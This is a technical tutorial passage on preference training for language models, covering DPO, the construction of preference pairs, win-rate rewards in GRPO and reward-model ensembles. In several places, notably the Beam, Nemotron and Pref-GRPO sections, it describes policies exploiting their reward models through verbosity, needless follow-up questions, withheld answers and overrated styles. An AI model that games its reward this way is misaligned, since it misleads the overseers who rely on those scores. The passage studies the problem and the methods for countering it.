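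Amini and colleagues tested the method by training GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They compared runs by reward, which a sentiment classifier measured, and by KL divergence from the starting model, then picked out those that no other run beat on both. All of these runs used an offset in the experiments with 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, and two-thirds did with 7,500. The same classifier also set the offsets, so the method had extra information about what the test measured. The benefit may be smaller with human labels, as the margin loss in *HelpSteer2-Preference* suggests.

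### Why the chosen response can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. Log-ratios of +1 for the preferred response and −2 for the rejected one therefore give the same loss as −1 and −4, even though in the second case the policy has become less likely to write the preferred response. IPO has the same limitation. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that both losses control the ratio of the two probabilities but not how far each one moves from the starting model.

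Responses share a network's parameters, so a training step that makes the rejected response less likely can also make the chosen one less likely. If each response had its own parameter, a step on one pair would always make the chosen response more likely. Suppose that raising parameter 1 by one unit adds 1 to the chosen response's log-probability and 2 to the rejected response's, while raising parameter 2 by one unit adds 1 to the rejected response's and doesn't change the chosen response's. The quickest way to widen the gap is to lower both parameters equally. Lowering each by 0.1 reduces the chosen response's log-probability by 0.1 and the rejected response's by 0.3. The gap grows by 0.2, but both responses become less likely. Probabilities add up to one, so the lost probability goes to other responses, which may be ones no annotator has judged.

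Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on two datasets in which Qwen 2.5 72B, a large open model from Alibaba, wrote the chosen responses and its 32B or 14B version wrote the rejected ones. The log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell, and these were the only two of 21 datasets that left the model worse than before. The researchers suspect that both responses in each pair were much better than anything the trained model could write, so making them less likely removed good behaviour. A fall in both log-probabilities may do less harm when the rejected response is bad.

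A common remedy adds a second term to the loss that rewards a high probability for the chosen response. *GroupDPO* (2026) reports runs with and without such a term, using a DPO variant that trains on groups of eight responses per prompt. Without the term, the average score on six maths benchmarks fell from 38.2 after 200 steps to 0 after 1,139. With the term and the same $\beta$, the average fell from 50.6 after 500 steps to 46.5 after 1,139. The scores do not measure how the probabilities changed, but a score of 0 on all six benchmarks means the policy had stopped producing usable answers.

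### Making the pairs

DPO trains a language model on a fixed list of response pairs, so a developer has to decide where the responses come from, who labels them, and which ones to pair.

When the policy's starting model writes both responses, the pairs contain mistakes that the policy itself makes. If the responses come from other models, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning the starting model on the chosen responses, so that it resembles the models that wrote them. Responses from other models can include text the policy would rarely write. They also go out of date less obviously, because the policy never wrote them. The policy's own samples become less typical of its output as it changes, so some developers follow a cautious round of DPO with training on fresh samples.

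The labels can come from people, AI judges, or one or more reward models. For instructions that a program can check, such as writing in lowercase, Lambert describes sampling one response with the instruction and one without it, so the pair needs no separate labelling. He adds that in such narrow domains, these pairs can work better than pairs chosen by judged quality.

With more than two responses per prompt, the developer also has to select. Suppose the policy writes five responses and a reward model scores them 4.1, 3.6, 3.5, 2.2 and 0.3. The first becomes the chosen response, and any of the others could be the rejected one:

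| Score of the rejected response | Gap | Predicted chance that the chosen one is better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 3.5 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 2.2 | 1.9 | 87% |
| 0.3 | 3.8 | 98% |

Pairing the best response with the worst gives the most reliable label. But if the worst response broke off mid-sentence, the pair trains the policy to finish its sentences, which it probably does already. The response that scored 2.2 is less extreme and may contain a more typical mistake, but choosing responses like it makes more of the labels wrong. Choosing extremes also tends to select the reward model's errors, because a top score is more likely than an average one to be too high, and a bottom score is more likely to be too low. If the reward model overrates long answers, the best-scoring response will tend to be longer than the worst.

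The recipe for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, uses a less strict rule for pairing answers. Several strong models answer about 271,000 prompts, GPT-4o scores the answers, and the recipe pairs the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with one of the lower-scoring ones. According to Geng and colleagues, the GPT-4o scoring alone costs about $10,000.

### Learning from two weak models

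Geng and colleagues tried a much cheaper way to build preference pairs. They kept Tülu 3's prompts and its 8-billion-parameter starting policy, but took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected response from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They didn't use a judge to compare the responses, because larger models in a family usually give better ones.

| Training data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
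| None (starting policy) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |

Qwen 2.5 3B averages only 57.5 on these benchmarks, so the policy scored well above the model it learned from. Under the researchers' *delta learning hypothesis*, a policy can improve by learning from the difference between two responses, even when neither is better than what it already writes. Imitating weak responses does not have this effect. In a separate test on data from older models, supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses cut Llama 3.1 8B's average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

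They also trained an 8B model to prefer its own responses to those of a 3B version. Its average score rose by 0.4 points, but fell by 0.7 when they swapped the labels so that the 3B responses were preferred. The gain is small, but the reversal suggests that it came from which responses were preferred and not from DPO training itself.

The paper proves a version of the idea for logistic regression, where a student learns to prefer one teacher's answers to those of a weaker teacher. Each model is represented as a direction, and its quality is how closely that direction lines up with the correct one. If the two teachers score 0.3 and 0.1, both are poor, but the difference between them still has a component of 0.2 in the correct direction. The difference also contains the teachers' mistakes, but with many dimensions these are nearly always unrelated to the student's own, so they do little harm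 at first. If training goes on too long, the student learns the mistakes too. The useful part of the signal also shrinks as the student improves.

The 21 datasets mentioned earlier cover every pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B. GPT-4o rated samples of each model's responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the difference between the two models' average ratings grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Raising the quality of the chosen responses helped until it matched that of the policy being trained, and added little beyond that. This is some evidence against always seeking the most extreme rejected response, though it concerns average differences between models, not the choice among several samples for one prompt.

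Using size as the label worked about as well as using a judge. GPT-4o's labels matched the size labels on 80.5% of pairs, and training on the same responses scored 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels and 63.4 with the size labels.

### Olmo 3 and the problem of shortcuts

*Olmo 3* (2025) applies the method to a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering. For 200,000 prompts, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. Further supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's responses made the policy worse, but training on pairs that set the same kind of responses against much weaker ones improved it. The developers also used this method because there were too few open reasoning models to provide a varied pool of responses for a judge to rank. For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, they combined size-based pairs with judged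 pairs and found that each kind added a benefit.

In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) later found that preference pairs generated by only two models worked less well than judged pairs written by many models. They took the prompts from an existing dataset of judged pairs, generated new responses with two models at a time, and trained OLMo 2 1B on both kinds of data. The judged pairs raised its average score on four benchmarks from 38.75% to 43.55%, while the two-model datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average. When Qwen3 4B's responses were preferred over Qwen3 0.6B's, three of six other trained models got worse, and the rest stayed level or gained much less than they did from the judged pairs.

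Their explanation is that any two models differ in style as well as quality. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller one in a share $p_r$. Someone who sees only whether a response has bullet points can then guess the label with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

With shares of 70% and 30%, the figure is 70%. More prompts don't help, because the same two models write every pair. In a mixed pool, a model that often uses bullet points is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so bullet points are a much less useful clue. They are still somewhat useful if better models use more of them.

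The shortcuts in these datasets were large. Qwen3 4B's response was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of pairs, whereas the chosen response was longer in 55% of the judged pairs. The OLMo 2 pairs had no such difference in length. But on primary-school maths problems, a simple classifier that saw only formatting ranked a chosen response above a rejected one 83% of the time in one two-model dataset and 100% in another. During training, policies learned to order the two-model pairs much more accurately than the judged ones, without scoring better on benchmarks.

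Curci and colleagues did not remove the stylistic differences and retrain, so the evidence linking those differences to poor results is indirect. They also tried drawing the responses from nine models instead of two, still without a judge. Three of the four policies gained more than they had with two models (Gemma 2 2B, for example, gained 2.0 points instead of 0.8), and the fourth gained slightly less. All four stayed well below their results with judged pairs. Too little variety therefore seems to explain part of the gap, and the lack of a judge's labels may well explain another part.

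The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Geng and colleagues got their best results with Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, a pair that Curci and colleagues did not test, and with policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters that had just finished supervised fine-tuning. Most of the policies in Curci and colleagues' later study were smaller or older. That study did include Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, the pair used to train Olmo 3, but with reasoning switched off. A pair of models can evidently work very well, but a developer can't count on that without testing it, and a judged pool is the safer default where one is available.

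### Direct training against reinforcement learning

If the Bradley–Terry model describes the annotators' choices perfectly and data are unlimited, DPO and reinforcement learning with a fitted reward model have the same optimal policy. Any difference in practice comes from limited data and imperfect training. DPO is simpler and takes less compute because it needs no sampling during training. Reinforcement learning scores responses that the policy generates during training, including kinds that appear in no preference pair. It can therefore correct new mistakes if the reward model gives them low scores, but the policy can learn to repeat them if the reward model wrongly gives them high scores.

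Rafailov and colleagues, who invented DPO, compared it with reinforcement learning using PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO did, and it matched or improved on existing methods in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. The tasks were narrow by today's standards and the researchers were testing their own method, so the results are weak evidence of how DPO and PPO compare on a current general-purpose model.

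Olmo 3 uses both methods in turn. For the 32B reasoning model, the scores after each stage were:

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | Then DPO | Then reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, judged by a model) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |

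DPO produced most of the improvement in programming and chat but made the model worse at following precise instructions. Reinforcement learning then raised that ability above its level before DPO. Continuing reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps raised the AIME 2025 score to 78.1 and the IFEval score to 93.8, while the AlpacaEval score fell back to 69.1. The developers also found that reinforcement learning improved the model more when it followed DPO than when it directly followed supervised fine-tuning.

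The table can't show which method makes better use of preference pairs. The reinforcement learning used about 105,000 prompts of its own, and its rewards came from answer checkers, test programs and an AI judge, not from a reward model trained on the DPO pairs.

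## When do win rates still serve as the reward in reinforcement learning?

A program can check a maths answer, but not whether one apology letter is better than another. For open-ended requests like writing a letter, several developers use a language model to compare the policy's responses, then convert its judgements into the reward. Win counts are usable as rewards here because the language model can compare new responses as soon as the policy generates them.

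### From verdicts to advantages

Suppose the policy samples four responses, A, B, C and D, to one prompt, and a judge compares all six pairs. A beats the other three, B beats C and D, and C beats D, so the win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.373. GRPO subtracts the mean from each win rate and divides the result by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

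Net wins of 3, 1, −1 and −3 give the same advantages as the win rates, because here the two differ only by an added constant and a scale factor, and GRPO removes both.

Any four responses that the judge ranks consistently get these advantages, however far apart they are in quality. Suppose a reward model scored the same responses like this:

| Response | Score | Advantage from scores | Advantage from win rates |
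| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5.0 | +0.64 | +1.34 |
| B | 4.9 | +0.58 | +0.45 |
| C | 4.8 | +0.52 | −0.45 |
| D | 1.0 | −1.73 | −1.34 |

Training on the scores mainly makes responses like D less likely. Training on the win rates also makes C less likely, although C is nearly as good as A.

If the scores were evenly spaced, such as 5.00, 4.99, 4.98 and 4.97, the last two columns would be identical. GRPO already removes the overall size of the gaps between scores, and win rates also remove their relative sizes.

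Win rates limit the effect of an extreme score. If the verdicts form a consistent ranking, the best of $G$ responses has an advantage of $\sqrt{3(G-1)/(G+1)}$, or 1.63 in a group of 16. With reward-model scores, a single outlier in the same group can have an advantage of almost 3.9. The limit helps if the outlier is the reward model's mistake, but hurts if the response really is that much better.

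Win rates can also turn noise into full-sized updates. If four responses are equally good and the judge picks every winner at random, the win counts still can't all be equal, because six wins don't divide evenly among four responses. In 24 of the 64 possible outcomes, the verdicts form a perfect ranking, and the advantages are the same as in the table. Letting the judge declare ties helps, because if every pair in a group ties, the rewards are identical and GRPO learns nothing from that group.

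### Which responses to compare

Comparing all pairs takes $G(G-1)/2$ judgments, which grows quickly with the size of the group. Two cheaper schedules are a ring, where the judge compares each response with the next and the last with the first, and a fixed anchor, where it compares every response with the same outside response. For 16 responses, the costs are:

| Schedule | Judgments | Comparisons per response | Opponents |
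| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs | 120 | 15 | The rest of the group |
| Ring | 16 | 2 | Two neighbours |
| Fixed anchor | 16 | 1 | One outside response |

Comparing each response only with its two neighbours in the ring gives a poor estimate of its win rate. If a response would beat 60% of the policy's other responses, the standard error of its measured win rate is about 13 percentage points with 15 random opponents and 35 points with two. The eighth-best of 16 responses has a 27% chance of being placed between two weaker ones, which would give it the same perfect win rate as the best response.

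The order of the ring therefore affects the win counts even when the judge makes no mistakes. If the four responses in the first example sit in the order A, B, C, D, they win 2, 1, 1 and 0 comparisons. In the order A, C, B, D, A and B each win twice, and C and D never win. Unbalanced opponents cause this error, as they did earlier, but here it occurs within a single training step.

Comparing every response with the same anchor is fair, but a plain win or loss gives only two possible rewards. Developers can get finer rewards by asking how much better or worse each response is than the anchor.

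Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, describe two more schedules from other work. One is a knockout tournament, which needs roughly $n \log n$ comparisons for $n$ responses. The other uses one of the policy's samples as the reference for the rest. They note that the work behind the second method doesn't measure how much this shortcut reduces performance.

### A ring of scores in Nemotron 3 Nano

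*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an open NVIDIA model with about 32 billion parameters. In the part of training based on human preferences, NVIDIA used a ring of comparisons but averaged the judge's scores instead of counting wins.

The judge is a generative reward model built on the much larger Qwen3 235B. Given the conversation and two responses, it generates an analysis of the responses' strengths and weaknesses. It then outputs a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for each response and a ranking score from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better) for the pair.

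NVIDIA trained the judge with GRPO, using the reward

$$R = -10\,I_{\text{format}} - |\hat{h}_1 - h_1| - |\hat{h}_2 - h_2| - |\hat{g} - g|.$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the correct helpfulness scores according to the training data, $g$ is the correct ranking score, and the hats mark the judge's predictions. $I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. If the correct values are 4, 2 and 2, and the judge predicts 4, 3 and 3, its reward is −2. A reward based only on the verdict would count this prediction as fully correct, since the judge still prefers the right response. NVIDIA also included each training pair in both orders, to discourage position bias.

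The policy then generates 16 responses to each prompt, and the ring needs 16 judgments instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each response appears in two judgments, once first and once second. If the judge adds half a point to whichever response comes first, every response's average rises by a quarter of a point, and GRPO removes this shift when it subtracts the group's mean.

A response's reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores. This reward depends much less on which neighbours the response has in the ring, because a response that deserves a 4 can get a 4 next to either a 5 or a 2. This works only if the judge uses the scale consistently, and a judge may well score a response higher when the other one is bad.

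If both responses get the same helpfulness score, the ranking score $g$ breaks the tie. The first response gains $3.5 - g$ points and the second loses the same amount. Two responses that each scored 4, with a ranking score of 3, end up with 4.5 and 3.5. With a ranking score of 1, the gap would be 5 points, larger than any possible gap between untied scores. This should be rare, because the judge would have to call the two responses equally helpful and also rank one far better.

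Training with this reward alone made the model write much longer chains of thought. The judge saw only the final answers, so the extra reasoning was not a way to impress it directly. NVIDIA responded by adding a length term that compares each response with the others in its group:

$$b_i = 0.5\,(u_i - \bar{u}), \qquad u_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the length of the reasoning. If four responses have 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the adjustments are +0.22, +0.09, −0.03 and −0.28. A second term does the same for the length of the answer. The response with the shortest reasoning and the one with the shortest answer can each earn a further 0.5, but only if their quality scores are in the top fifth of the group.

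NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training with no loss of accuracy. However, the length term always gives the shortest response half a point more than the longest, even if their lengths differ by only a few tokens.

### Nemotron-Cascade 2 goes back to all pairs

In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained another NVIDIA model from the same base model. They used the same kind of judge, the same way of combining scores and the same length control, but went back to comparing all 120 pairs. They said this was to get high-quality training signals.

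If the judge's errors are independent, averaging 15 scores per response instead of two cuts the random error by a factor of about 2.7. Over about 30 steps of 128 prompts each, comparing all pairs requires roughly 460,000 written judgments, compared with 61,000 for a ring.

Nemotron-Cascade 2 scores 83.5 on ArenaHard v2, a chat benchmark, and Nemotron 3 Nano scores 67.7. But Yang and colleagues also changed the fine-tuning data and most of the other training stages, so the comparison doesn't show whether the extra judgments helped. Neither team reports testing a ring directly against all pairs.

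The case for comparing all pairs is stronger when each judgment takes little compute. Here the judge had about 235 billion parameters and wrote out its reasoning, while the policy had about 30 billion.

### The same scores as win rates

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared scores with win rates more directly, although they trained an image generator, the open model FLUX.1-dev, rather than a language model. They used GRPO with eight images per prompt.

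Training on scores produced images that the reward models overrated. With HPSv2, the scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated, and image quality collapsed around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

Wang and colleagues argue that GRPO contributes to the problem. Reward models give similar images nearly equal scores, so the standard deviation of the scores is small, and GRPO turns trivial differences into large advantages when it divides by it. They therefore had a different model compare the images in pairs, and used each image's win rate as the reward.

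That changes both the judge and the form of the reward. To separate the effects of the two changes, they also ran a version that kept the UnifiedReward scores but used them only to decide which image won each pair.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Same scores, converted to win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 |
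| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Both benchmarks test whether an image matches its prompt. On UniGenBench, which the researchers built themselves, the full method beats training on scores by 5.84 points. Converting the scores to win rates accounts for only 0.70 of those points, which could easily be variation between training runs. The other 5.14 came with the switch to the pairwise judge. On GenEval, the conversion accounts for 0.85 of the full method's 3.25-point lead.

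The conversion had a more visible effect on stability. The sample images drifted much less towards a dark style. Wang and colleagues conclude that relative comparison is the main stabilising factor, but the evidence is mostly visual.

Their explanation also seems incomplete, because GRPO divides win rates by their standard deviation too. Four images with scores of 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03 get the same advantages whether GRPO uses the scores or the win rates. Converting scores to win rates matters only when the gaps between scores are uneven, so it may help mainly by limiting the effect of extreme scores. In a group of eight images, the largest possible advantage is 2.65 with scores and 1.53 with win rates from a consistent ranking.

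In a separate test, the researchers reversed a random 10% of the pairwise verdicts. The UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the result of using scores as the reward. Random errors partly cancel out over an image's seven comparisons, but a bias that affects all seven does not. For example, if the judge always prefers the darker image, the darkest of the eight wins every comparison.

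With eight images per prompt, computing the rewards for one step took 7 seconds with pairwise judgments and 3 seconds with scores. With 16 images, it took 22 seconds with pairwise judgments and 5 seconds with scores. These times are for four graphics processors used only for judging.

The number of requests implies that the judge saw each pair only once, in one order. If that order was arbitrary, position bias would mostly have added noise rather than favoured a particular kind of image.

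Developers who already have a scalar reward model can convert its scores to win rates without calling the model again, so trying this when training becomes unstable takes little extra compute.

### A fixed anchor in Beam

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight language model with 501 billion parameters from the company Reflection. To make the model more helpful in open-ended conversation, the developers gave each prompt one anchor response, written by another model. They used the first candidate that passed checks for factual accuracy and up-to-date information as the anchor, and dropped the 2.6% of prompts for which no candidate passed.

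A generative reward model compared each of the policy's answers with the anchor on nine qualities, including correctness, focus and tone. It gave one of five verdicts, from strongly against the policy's answer to strongly in favour, and the developers mapped these to rewards between 0 and 1.

For each prompt, the policy's answer was always in the same position, either first or second. Suppose the five verdict levels are worth 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and position bias raises every verdict by one level. Answers that should get 0.25 and 0.5 instead get 0.5 and 0.75, so the difference between them stays the same. But answers that should get 0.75 and 1 both get 1, so the fixed order can't fully correct a strong bias.

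The developers found that verdicts worked better than two alternatives:

- *Pointwise scores*, where the judge rates one answer at a time, used only about a quarter of the reward range within each group.
- *Preference logits*, taken from the judge's probabilities for its verdict, gave almost the maximum reward even when the quality difference was slight or absent.

GRPO's rescaling would normally undo the first problem, but the developers also subtracted a penalty for long answers. A fixed penalty counts about four times as much if the quality scores cover only a quarter of their usual range. The second problem resembles the one in *RRC*, where written critiques pushed the verdict's probability close to 0 or 1.

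The strength of the anchor mattered too. The policy won nearly every comparison against weak anchors from the start, so its answers all got almost the same reward. Anchors from mid-sized models gave useful rewards at first, but the policy had become too strong for them by the end of training.

The first two versions of the recipe failed. In the first, the policy's rating on held-out prompts peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. The second used stronger judges and anchors, but its rating plateaued early. The third also fixed known exploits, and its rating rose throughout training. The versions differed in several ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of any one change.

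Comparing answers with an anchor did not stop the policy from gaming the reward, so the developers added two graders to penalise common tricks. One detected unnecessary content, such as needless follow-up questions. The other detected answers that withheld content, for example by asking for clarification instead of answering. The developers based each penalty's weight on how often its grader agreed with human labels.

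They also collected new human judgments on 200 to 300 prompts every two weeks, because people's priorities changed as the model improved. People cared most about coverage of the question in early versions and more about focus in later ones. In the final check, the automatic judge predicted that Beam would beat GLM 5.2, a competing open model, 56.5% of the time, and human raters preferred Beam 56.3% of the time. This close match supports the recipe as a whole, including the regular human checks.

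### Winning against the policy's own samples

When all pairs of responses are compared, a response's win rate estimates its chance of beating a new sample from the current policy. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy et al., 2024) uses this win rate as the reward in a method called self-play preference optimisation. The policy samples several attempts at a task, a preference model compares them, and each attempt's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

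The opponents change as the policy learns, so the response with the highest win rate can change too. In the earlier example with five annotators, A beats B by three votes to two, but B has the highest Borda score. If the policy starts by giving each answer a third of the time, the expected win rates against its own samples are 57% for A, 63% for B and 30% for C, counting a comparison of identical answers as half a win. Training therefore favours B at first and makes C rare. Once the policy gives only A and B, half the time each, A wins 55% of its comparisons and B 45%, so training starts to favour A.

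With a fixed pool of opponents, B would have stayed ahead. Self-play instead moves the policy towards the Nash learning equilibrium, which in this example is to always give A. If preferences form a cycle, the policy can keep moving between responses, and the guarantee applies to the average of the policies over training. The proof assumes a particular class of learning algorithms and doesn't cover GRPO's rescaling and clipping.

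Swamy and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks. It learned more efficiently than methods that train a reward model and handled noisy and cyclic preferences. They did not test it on long written answers, where the judge's biases may be a bigger problem.

### Rewards without a fixed standard

When a judge compares all pairs within a group of replies, the average win rate is always 50%. Sixteen rude replies can get the same rewards as sixteen excellent ones, so a chart of the average reward can't show whether the policy is improving.

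This matters less for the GRPO update, which subtracts the group's average from any reward. It matters more when developers combine the win rate with another term, such as a length penalty of up to 0.3. With scores, this penalty can outweigh a trivial difference in quality but not a large one, whereas with win rates it counts the same in both cases.

With an anchor, the average reward shows how the policy compares with an outside standard. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), from the language-model team at the online retailer Shopee, describes a judge that labels each response as better than, similar to or worse than a reference answer. The team argues that this prevents responses near the group's average from getting an advantage with the wrong sign. But GRPO still subtracts the group's average reward, so a "similar" response gets a positive advantage in a weak group and a negative one in a strong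 group. If the judge labels every response "better", the group provides no training signal.

Song and colleagues propose training a judge that scores one response at a time, so that 16 responses need 16 judgments and the scores are comparable between groups. Their method still learns from preference pairs. The judge writes several critiques of the chosen response and several of the rejected one, each ending in a score. In one version, each critique of the chosen response earns a reward equal to the share of the rejected response's scores that its own score beats:

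$$r_i = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} \mathbb{1}\big(s_i^{\text{chosen}} > s_j^{\text{rejected}}\big).$$

So the win rate trains the judge, which then gives the policy pointwise scores. Song and colleagues report that their judges trained policies better than pairwise judges did, and much more efficiently. But Reflection found that pairwise verdicts worked better than pointwise scores for Beam. The two teams used different judges, so the quality of the pointwise judge may explain the disagreement.

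## How are several reward models combined into one score?

A policy can learn to exploit the mistakes of a single reward model. One remedy is to train several reward models for the same target and combine their outputs, because if one model overrates a response, the others may not. Such a group is a *reward-model ensemble*, and each model in it is a *member*.

### Making the members different

Combining members that all make the same mistakes achieves nothing. Suppose each member's scores have errors with variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. The average of $K$ members then has an error variance of

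$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

With five members and a correlation of 0.2 between them, averaging cuts the variance to 36% of a single member's. With a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls only to 84%, and adding more members can't bring it below 80%.

The easiest way to make the reward models in an ensemble differ is to change the fine-tuning seed, which sets the random starting weights of each model's output layer and the order of its training pairs. Developers can also vary the learning rate or train each model on a different sample of the preference pairs. Christiano and colleagues, who averaged several reward models in 2017, drew a separate random sample of pairs for each model.

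Changing the pretraining seed means training the underlying language model from scratch for every member of the ensemble. This takes far more compute, but *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which varying the pretraining seed made ensembles more effective. Starting the members from existing base models that different companies trained takes less compute. These models have different strengths, as the gap in maths between reward models built on Qwen and on Llama showed.

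Reward model copies saved at different points of one training run require no extra training, but they seem too alike to combine well. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, saw no gain from an ensemble of such copies. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, got worse results from combining them than from combining models from separate runs.

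A different seed or base model doesn't correct the labels. If annotators favour long answers, every member can learn to do the same.

### Mean, minimum, variance penalty and vote

Suppose three members score two responses, X and Y, to the same prompt:

| | X | Y | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | Y |
| Member 2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | Y |
| Member 3 | 1.9 | −0.5 | X |
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.33 | Y |
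| Majority vote | 1 vote | 2 votes | Y |
| Minimum | 1.9 | −0.5 | X |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 2.00 | −0.71 | X |

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty as rewards for a policy. The variance is the sum of squared deviations from the mean, divided by the number of members minus one. It is 0.01 for X and 6.08 for Y, so X scores higher if the penalty coefficient is above about 0.055.

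The right choice depends on why member 3 scored Y so low. If Y contains an invented fact that only member 3 detected, X is probably better. If member 3 wrongly penalized a harmless feature of Y, taking the minimum rejects a good response.

Suppose an ensemble has three members, and each independently overrates a bad response 10% of the time. Taking the minimum score lets a bad response through only when all three overrate it, which happens 0.1% of the time. A majority vote lets it through when at least two do, which happens 2.8% of the time. But if each member also underrates a good response 10% of the time, the minimum wrongly rejects 27% of good responses, compared with 2.8% for the vote.

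Taking the minimum score is meant to guard against overrated responses, which turn up more often than they would by chance because reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards high scores. It helps less if the reward models share their mistakes.

### Aligning the scores

Adding the same constant to all of a member's scores for a prompt doesn't change how well that member fits the preference labels. Suppose member 3's scores for this prompt were 3 points higher, at 4.9 for X and 2.5 for Y. It would still favour X by 2.4 points, but the ensemble's minimum would now be 2.0 for X and 2.5 for Y, which favours Y. The variance penalty would also switch to favouring Y, with scores of 3.0 for Y and 1.6 for X.

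The mean and the vote don't have this problem. A constant raises both responses' means equally and doesn't change which response a member prefers.

Before using the minimum or a variance penalty, a developer should therefore align the members' scores. One method is to have each member score several responses to the same prompt, then subtract that member's average from its scores for the prompt. Fisch and colleagues use responses from the starting model. If member 3's scores all rise by 3 points, its average rises by 3 too, and the aligned scores stay the same. Using a single reference response takes less compute, but if one member scores it too high or too low, all that member's aligned scores for the prompt shift.

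GRPO subtracts the group mean, but this does not help if it happens after taking the minimum. The developer has to subtract each member's mean before combining their scores.

Members can also differ in the spread of their scores, and the one with the widest spread then has the most influence on the mean. Christiano and colleagues normalised each model's output before averaging. Members trained by regression on the same rating scale need less correction because the ratings determine both the level and the spread of their scores.

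### One formula behind the rules

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula whose limits are the mean and the minimum. The variance penalty approximates this formula. The paper treats a response's reward $r$ as uncertain, with a distribution $p$. For an ensemble, $p$ gives each member's score the same probability.

An imaginary opponent then replaces $p$ with another distribution $Q$ to make the expected reward as low as possible, but has to pay $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $Q$ from $p$. The *effective reward* is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

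$$\tilde{r} = \min_{Q}\; \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[r] + \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[Q\,\|\,p]\Big\}.$$

The solution follows the same steps as the derivation of the optimal policy. Define

$$Q^{*}(r) = \frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{p}[e^{-r/\beta}]},$$

which moves probability towards the lower scores. Writing out the KL divergence between $Q$ and $Q^{*}$ and rearranging gives, for any $Q$,

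$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[r] + \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[Q\,\|\,p] = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[Q\,\|\,Q^{*}].$$

The last term is never negative, and it is zero when $Q = Q^{*}$. The effective reward is therefore

$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

When $\beta$ is large, the opponent can barely change the distribution, and the effective reward approaches the mean. When $\beta$ is small, it approaches the minimum, and with $K$ members it is never more than $\beta \log K$ above it. Expanding the formula in powers of $1/\beta$ gives

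$$\tilde{r} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma^2$ is the variance and $\kappa_3$ measures how lopsided the distribution is. Stopping after the variance gives the variance penalty, with a coefficient of $1/(2\beta)$. This is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution. The coefficient of 0.5 in the example corresponds to $\beta = 1$.

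| $\beta$ | X, effective reward | Y, effective reward | Y, variance penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.12 | 2.03 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.57 | −0.71 |
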